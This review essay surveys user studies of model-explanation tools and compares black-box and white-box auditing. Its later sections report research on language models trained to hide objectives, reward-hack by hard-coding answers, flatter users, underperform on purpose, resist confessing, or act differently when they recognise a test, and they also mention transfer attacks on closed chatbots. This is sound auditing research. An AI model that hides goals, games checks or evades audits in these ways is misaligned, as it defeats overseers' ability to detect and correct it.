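The team built Gamut to answer these questions and watched 12 data scientists use it for an hour and a half each. All 12 answered the questions they were set. They asked what-if questions often, but searched for similar cases only a couple of times each. Participants new to machine learning favoured explanations of single cases, while the most expert moved easily between single cases and curves for the whole model. When the researchers asked about interactivity, participants couldn't think of a way to do the task without it.

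Gamut displays only GAMs, which are readable by design. The curves it shows are the model's own components, so a user can add up their heights at a house's feature values and get the exact prediction. Partial dependence curves for a neural network look similar but don't generally add up to its predictions, and people may find them harder to use correctly.

Hohman and colleagues also report that participants were eager to rationalise an explanation without first asking whether it was correct.

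Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this habit by planting problems in census data. One was almost the same as the fault behind the glucose valley in Prospector. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, which made predicted income spike at 38. They then gave 11 data scientists the data, a trained model and a display of either a GAM's own curves or SHAP charts for a model made of decision trees.

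Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age 38, although one question asked directly about age and income. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but only one noticed a job category that appeared under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

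In a survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about it and rated it about as ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. The GAM's curves were easier to read than the SHAP charts, and people who used the curves answered more questions correctly.

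Kaur and colleagues call this over-trust. Some participants trusted a tool because it was public and popular, and others because they had never seen a model displayed before. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the rearranged charts.

However, even experienced users find some displays difficult. The users who tried *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how features interact, all knew machine learning well, but every one struggled with the display of interactions. Only three eventually felt that they understood it. The users' ratings of the tool were still largely positive.

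### Counterfactuals and curves since 2025

Newer experiments have moved from testing whether explanations help to comparing particular kinds. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) studied counterfactuals with 236 people who estimated house prices with help from a model. A point counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted a higher price for a house of 130 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 120 to 140 square metres. Other participants saw feature importance scores or no explanation.

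When people could see the model's prediction, those given interval counterfactuals estimated the true price better than those given no explanation. Those given point counterfactuals did not clearly do so. The researchers conclude that intervals are superior, but they also report no significant difference between the types of explanation, so it remains unclear whether intervals are better than points.

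None of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's output for new houses. The interval group made better use of the predictions, but the test gave no evidence that they had learned how the model worked.

Röber and colleagues also tested trust through behaviour, by letting people choose between their own estimate and the model's. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group, which was usually the better choice because people's own estimates tended to have larger errors. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, this difference between the groups disappeared because every group relied on the model most of the time.

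*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that interactive counterfactuals raised stated trust and perceived understanding compared with static explanations. This conflicts with the admissions experiment, in which trust did not change. Participants also often judged a decision to be fair if they could understand it. This suggests caution about the higher trust, because a lender could use an unfair rule that is easy to understand.

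People may also read something into a display that isn't there. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer, but otherwise they often made up an assumption that let them answer anyway. Some judged a feature's importance by how its ICE curve looked, although such a curve doesn't show how much a feature, such as an applicant's late payments, contributed to the present score.

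Giving these people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that detects when the current chart cannot answer a question, explains why, and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that a chart could not support, both for ICE curves and for feature importance.

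Doctors may need the same kind of warning. A health expert interviewed for *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) liked what-if displays because they let users adjust a patient's drugs and doses and "see how these changes affect the patient's blood pressure". But the display shows only how the model's predicted blood pressure changes.

Some recent studies are too small or indirect to settle much. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had 20 people generate and interpret partial dependence plots and other explanations, but its goals were to assess usability and satisfaction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measured how accurately 25 people read feature plots, but everyone answered questions about the new kind of model before the older kind, so practice could have affected the comparison. *Neural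 Transparency* (2025) tested an interface that displays a model's internals, and its users rated their own ability to predict unwanted behaviour about the same as a control group did.

### Reading the chart and knowing the method

People may misread these displays partly because they can read a chart without knowing how the computer produced it. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this knowledge separately. They define model literacy as knowing how an analysis model turns data into results and how to interpret those results.

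One experiment tested 44 university students on scatterplots made with PCA and t-SNE, two common methods for reducing data with many features to two dimensions. Each axis of a PCA plot is a weighted sum of the original features. In a t-SNE plot, nearby points are usually similar, but the distance between far-apart points means little, so someone who doesn't know this will read too much into a wide gap.

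| Type of question | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the method | 68% correct | 71% correct |
| Using the plot to analyse data | 58% correct | 57% correct |

The students correctly answered 97% of basic questions about reading a scatterplot, so their trouble with the analysis did not come from reading the charts. Those who knew more about a method did better at using its plots, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE.

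The correlation doesn't prove that teaching people the method would improve their analysis, since able or careful students may do better on both kinds of question. Each knowledge test also had only five questions, and answers to the PCA questions weren't very consistent with one another. Neither method predicts anything, so the study's results apply to partial dependence plots only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because a reader can find the height of a partial dependence curve at a BMI of 15 without knowing that the program gave that BMI to every patient in the data, including the heavy ones.

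Xia and colleagues recommend that researchers who evaluate a tool report whether users' knowledge of the underlying model was assumed, measured or supported. Otherwise, researchers may blame the chart for a mistake that came from a user misunderstanding the method.

### Why the case reports look better

The case reports describe users who found serious faults by looking at model outputs, but in the experiments people often missed faults, misread charts or gained very little. Part of the difference comes from who the users were and how long they had. The five data scientists who used Prospector spent four months on models they were developing. Kaur's survey took about 44 minutes and used a model that participants had never seen and could not explore for themselves.

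The tasks also differed. Someone debugging a model can investigate anything that looks strange and check the code, while a participant in an experiment usually has to answer a set question, whether or not the display shows the answer. Still, most of Kaur's 11 data scientists missed the fault, even though they had the data and a question that directed them to it.

A team also needs only one person to notice a fault, whereas an experiment measures how often individuals do. Four of 11 people noticed the false ages. At that rate, the probability that at least one of five people working independently would notice is about 90%. A team of five could therefore well have discovered the glucose valley even if most individuals would miss such things.

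Selective reporting probably explains much of the rest, since a tool's builders choose which cases to publish. Comparisons that might reveal failures are rare. Chatzimparmpas tabulated 542 visualisation techniques, of which only 27 had a comparative evaluation. Röber and colleagues cite a count in which just 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactuals had tested it on users.

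## Comparisons with inspecting a model's internals

Unlike the linear models in the experiments with people, a large neural network has billions of weights, so people need special tools to learn anything from its internals. To compare those tools with black-box ones, researchers have mostly used AI agents instead of people, which can repeat the same investigation hundreds of times.

### What gradients, activations and weights add

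A neural network computes its output in layers. Someone with white-box access can read the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next, and can read or change the weights. They can also compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input feature.

An outsider can estimate a gradient with queries. For a patient with 1,000 numerical features, the program queries the model once with the patient's real values, then once more for each feature, raising only that feature by a small step. The estimate for feature j is

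[f(x with feature j raised) − f(x)] / size of the step

This takes 1,001 queries. A program with access to the network gets all 1,000 rates from one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers. The backward pass takes about as much computing as one or two forward passes, so the whole gradient takes about as much as two or three queries.

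White-box access saves more queries when a model has more features. Perer's toy diabetes model has five, so six queries are enough to estimate its gradient and white-box access would save almost nothing. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating the gradient would take 150,529 queries. Even those queries may fail if a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, because a small change to an input may not change the rounded score.

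Gradients also miss effects that larger edits to the input reveal. A decision tree's output is constant between its split points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, however much the tree relies on the feature. Even in a neural network, the gradient at a glucose level of 105 does not show a jump in risk at 140. A single query at 145 would reveal the jump in either model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor can compare its answers to liberal and conservative users, but may not think of the topics where the pandering happens. With access to the chatbot's activations, its internal numbers, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to predict from them whether a user is liberal or conservative. If this proves impossible, the chatbot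 is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A successful classifier wouldn't prove pandering, though, since a network may record a user's politics without using it.

An auditor with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Querying the original model can't replace this test.

### Describing an image classifier without gradients

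To find out what an image classifier has learned about a class, white-box researchers often use gradients to search for an image that gets the highest possible score for it. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, present a way to run a similar search using only the classifier's output probabilities:

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short description, starting with "a picture of a random object".
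2. The classifier returns the probability that the picture belongs to the chosen class.
3. The program turns the latest change in probability into an instruction in words, such as to make small adjustments or to try a very different subject.
4. One language model suggests edits to the description, another rewrites it, and the loop starts again.

The program also draws the most promising words one at a time and reports the five that score highest. For the class "snorkel", one classifier often responded to water, waves or marine animals instead of the snorkel.

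Carnemolla and colleagues compared UNBOX with three methods that use a classifier's weights. Two of these, WWW and CLIPDissect, also need a set of sample images, while DEXTER does not. The table shows how closely each method's words matched the correct class names and real images of the classes, for two classifiers with different designs, ResNet50 and ViT:

| Method | Names, ResNet50 | Names, ViT | Images, ResNet50 | Images, ViT |
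|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW (weights and images) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| CLIPDissect (weights and images) | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| DEXTER (weights) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX (probabilities only) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX beat DEXTER in every comparison and was the best method at matching ViT's class names. WWW did better than UNBOX on images for both classifiers, and CLIPDissect was well ahead on ResNet50. So a search without internal access can compete with some white-box methods, though not consistently with the best one.

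However, matching the class name is a questionable measure of success. One classifier recognised the "space bar" class from general scenes of typing. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a method that correctly described those scenes would lose points because its description didn't match "space bar". A better test would use classifiers with known faults. They also tested UNBOX on two datasets with known misleading cues, such as birds photographed against water or land. UNBOX produced its words from the classifier's probabilities alone, but the repair needed the training data. They used the words to sort the training images into groups and then retrained the classifier. The lowest accuracy for any group of birds was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 90.5% with DEXTER's words.

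The search is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, and a class can take up to 1,000 steps, or just over four hours. Covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, could take 174 days. UNBOX can also fail when a classifier relies on something hard to put into words, such as the texture of the foliage behind howler monkeys. And it needs exact probabilities, because it reacts to changes as small as 0.0001. A service that returns only the most likely class would provide almost no useful information.

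### How much access an auditor needs

Companies usually decide what outside auditors may see. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, and they point out that auditors also can't test a system's parts separately. If a filter blocks a chatbot's worst answers, for example, an auditor who sees only the filtered answers can't tell how the chatbot would behave if the filter failed. The results also depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

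They also argue that gradient searches find failures that people would never think to look for, such as strings of apparent nonsense that make a language model misbehave. An outsider who can't access a closed model's internals can partly get around this by running the search on an open model and trying the results on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this approach. But an auditor who finds nothing this way can't tell whether the closed model is safe or just different from the open one.

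Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access as well, meaning access to the training data, code and internal test results. The case reports from Prospector and the What-If Tool support them. Model outputs revealed the dip in the glucose curve and the strangely high health predictions, but people needed the data or the code, not the weights, to find the causes.

Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box tools through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Outside AI, the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle company secrets.

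Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what access an auditor needs. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. The first three may reveal bad practice, but they don't determine how the system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Only the finished model does, so Cen and Alur treat the weakest form of access to it, the ability to send queries, as the necessary minimum.

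Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in querying a model. Queries needn't expose trade secrets, and an auditor can test situations that haven't happened yet. Because queries don't depend on how a model is built, a regulator can use the same test for every company and keep using it after a company changes its model. Cen and Alur also compare auditing a hiring algorithm with auditing human recruiters, who could hide their real preferences during the test. They write that an algorithm's answers are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because a company could connect auditors to a different version of the model, and a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

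Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries are not always enough. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. This unintentionally promoted emotional content, a problem the company didn't detect until 2019. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it, but one who only sent queries would have had to infer the formula from the ranking of posts, and still would not have known what the developers intended.

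Cen and Alur decide how much more access an audit needs by treating it as a statistical test. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f, and the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a rule that two groups' approval rates must be within 5 percentage points of each other, g is the gap between the rates minus 5 points. For a rule against ever causing serious harm, g is the worst harm over all permitted inputs minus the allowed limit.

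These examples explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. Sampling works well for approval rates because they are averages. If a lender approves about 30% of each group, 1,000 queries per group will usually measure the gap to within 4 percentage points, and more queries will reduce the error. But a sample can easily miss a system's worst case. Query access is therefore a reasonable basis for auditing a lender's approval rates, but a weak one for showing that a system has no dangerous rare behaviour, which is the kind of claim Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with.

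### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Both papers rely more on argument than on measured comparisons. To measure how much each kind of access helps, researchers need a model with a fault they already know about. They can make one by training a language model to behave in an unusual way and not to admit it when asked. They then give an investigator some tools and check whether it finds the behaviour.

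Anthropic ran such a test with people in 2025. The model had learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring system used to train it, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much their access or tools mattered, rather than skill or luck, and nobody can repeat the test with people who already know the answer.

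Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test with an AI investigator. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. They taught each behaviour to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, in two ways: with example conversations that demonstrated it, and with documents that described the model as having it. They then trained each model not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

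The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

The black-box tools let the investigator do more than chat with the model. With text completion, the model continued a piece of raw text instead of answering a message. With user sampling, it wrote what a user might say next. With prefilling, the investigator chose the first words of the model's answer. Each tool also had an automated version, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results.

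The white-box tools read or changed the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into patterns with short labels. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer into the words most strongly associated with them. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations, for example to push the model towards honesty.

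| Investigator's tools | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and a plain version of one of these tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same test and reported that the best white-box tool, meaning one that read or changed activations, reached 44%. So the best black-box tools beat it.

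The investigator rarely found the favouritism towards one company's researchers by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With automated user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confessing. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often invented people who said they worked at that company, so the investigator knew what to test.

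### How far the AuditBench result goes

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. This table compares the average for the five white-box tools with chat alone:

| Taught through | Training against confessing | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | stronger | down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | weaker | almost no change, at about 34% |
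| Demonstrations | stronger | down 3.8 points |

Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two sets of models taught through documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models taught through demonstrations. It probably did so well on the models taught through documents because a model trained on documents about itself tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

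An outsider may not have access to the tools that performed best either. Many companies offer customers only a chat window, and an investigator limited to chat did worse than one with the best white-box tool. Because "black-box" covers different levels of access, an auditor negotiating with a company should ask specifically for text completion and prefilling.

The plain black-box tools were no more useful than chat alone, so the success of the black-box tools depended on the automation. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, investigators never used it. They also failed to follow up on good evidence from the white-box tools. When they investigated a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder revealed patterns in the input and output formats of programming problems, but they asked general questions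 about puzzles and code. The data scientists who saw the false spike at age 38 and explained it away made a similar mistake. Honesty steering caused the opposite problem, because the steered models often produced false confessions that investigators then pursued.

### When the model gives its reasons

A language model can output the reason for its decision, which may make black-box methods look better than they are. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named features. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the features. Some models learned to give the true reason for each decision, some a false reason based on other features, and some no reason.

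An AI investigator saw ten random cases with the model's decisions, inferred a rule and used it to predict the model's other decisions. It could also see either the model's stated reasons or the output of one white-box tool for the same ten cases. The table shows how often its predictions were right:

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
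| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient-based tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Stated reasons were the best guide when they were true but slightly harmful when they were false. The best gradient-based tool helped in every case, by about 4 to 6 points, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder made little difference. According to Zhong and colleagues, this is because the gradients mostly reflected whether a feature affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which feature the model was processing, even if it had no effect on the decision.

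The investigator in this test couldn't choose its own queries, so it was more like someone reading a list of past decisions than someone adjusting inputs with sliders. An inspector who could edit the features one at a time would see directly which ones changed a given decision, which is much of what the gradients provided. Zhong and colleagues name this kind of querying as a next step. Outside knowledge also made up for most of the missing access. A simple program that saw only the ten decisions but knew the rule was a small decision tree was right 77.1% of the time when the models had no training in giving reasons and 78.5% when they gave false reasons.

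### Biases that the model doesn't mention

Stated reasons also mattered in a medical test in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026). The researchers trained language models to answer medical questions with one of three biases. Depending on the bias, a model was more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the answers, so any reasoning a model wrote out reflected the original model's behaviour.

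Wang and colleagues showed an AI auditor ten biased answers, let it question the model being audited, and had it describe the bias it suspected. Another model scored the description from 1 to 5. Across 163 models, the auditor's success using queries alone had a correlation of 0.79 with how often each model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning when it gave a biased answer. The auditor tended to find a bias when the model stated it and miss it otherwise.

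The 163 models cover all three biases, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the biases rather than between models with the same bias. The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped with the race bias, but one of them, honesty steering, lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 points.

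A bias that a model never mentions can still show up in its answers. Wang and colleagues confirmed each bias by comparing the model's answers to questions with and without the relevant detail about the patient, which only requires querying the model. An auditor can run this test whatever the model writes in its reasoning, but has to think of changing the patient's race to find a racial bias. Systematically editing many patient details is therefore a safer way to find unstated biases than asking questions and reading the replies.

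### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Companies mostly worry about behaviour that nobody planted, which may be easier or harder to find than planted behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They taught each habit in several ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

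White-box tools still found the habit much more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic way to plant the habit, mixing examples of it into a model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Tests with planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well white-box tools work.

Conversely, some of the poor results for white-box tools may come from damaged test models. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to show a behaviour can damage its general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

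The most direct way to avoid both problems is to study behaviour that arose by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search a language model's answers for odd behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, parameter names apparently led the model to misstate the range of a random-number function. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

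Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether white-box tools could help predict the results of such experiments. A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate when it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Each of these tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another AI model spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

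They suggest that the difference arises because a planted behaviour can leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, that word may be active inside it during an unrelated conversation, where it stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is often something in the prompt, such as the name "max", and the tools also pick up everything else in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

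No other method can beat querying the model for behaviours like these, because anyone who can send the edited prompt can see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid this, because it would have revealed the answer. They also kept only behaviours that a clear edit to the prompt could explain, so their collection leaves out the cases where white-box tools might be most valuable. For example, a model might behave well because it has classified the prompt as a likely test, even though its output doesn't mention this. It may be impossible to edit the prompt in a way that changes this classification and nothing else.

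### A limit of the access or of the tools

Someone with full white-box access can also send queries, so in principle the access can't make an investigation worse. When investigators in AuditBench did worse with a white-box tool than with chat alone, the cause must have been the tool's output or how they used it. Better tools or more capable investigators could prevent this.

It is less clear how much the best possible tools could reveal beyond what queries do. Karvonen and colleagues consider several explanations for their result. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case tools would have to trace the computation through the weights. Or activations may contain the information, but current tools may not extract it or investigators may not ask for it properly. The *Pando* results give some support to the view that tools are the problem, at least for simple rules,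 because gradients helped and sparse autoencoders did not when both were applied to the same networks and the same ten cases.

White-box access lets researchers add weights to a model as well as read its activations. Shenoy and colleagues built an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to models not used in training. With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for automated text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one point.

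The adapter may be more useful where other methods have failed. In an earlier test, ten black-box and white-box methods failed to reliably identify two models trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't underperform. Such answers are a useful warning sign, but false alarms are too common for them to be proof. A copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 audit described two of 52 trained behaviours without the adapter. With it, the model described 16, but never the objective behind them.

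The tools are still changing quickly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) modified one of the tools that had failed to help Karvonen's predictor. Their version combines activations from several layers and several points in the text, and produces fewer false statements. It did better on tests such as detecting when a misleading hint had influenced a model. Longer training helped at first but eventually made it worse at some of these tests.
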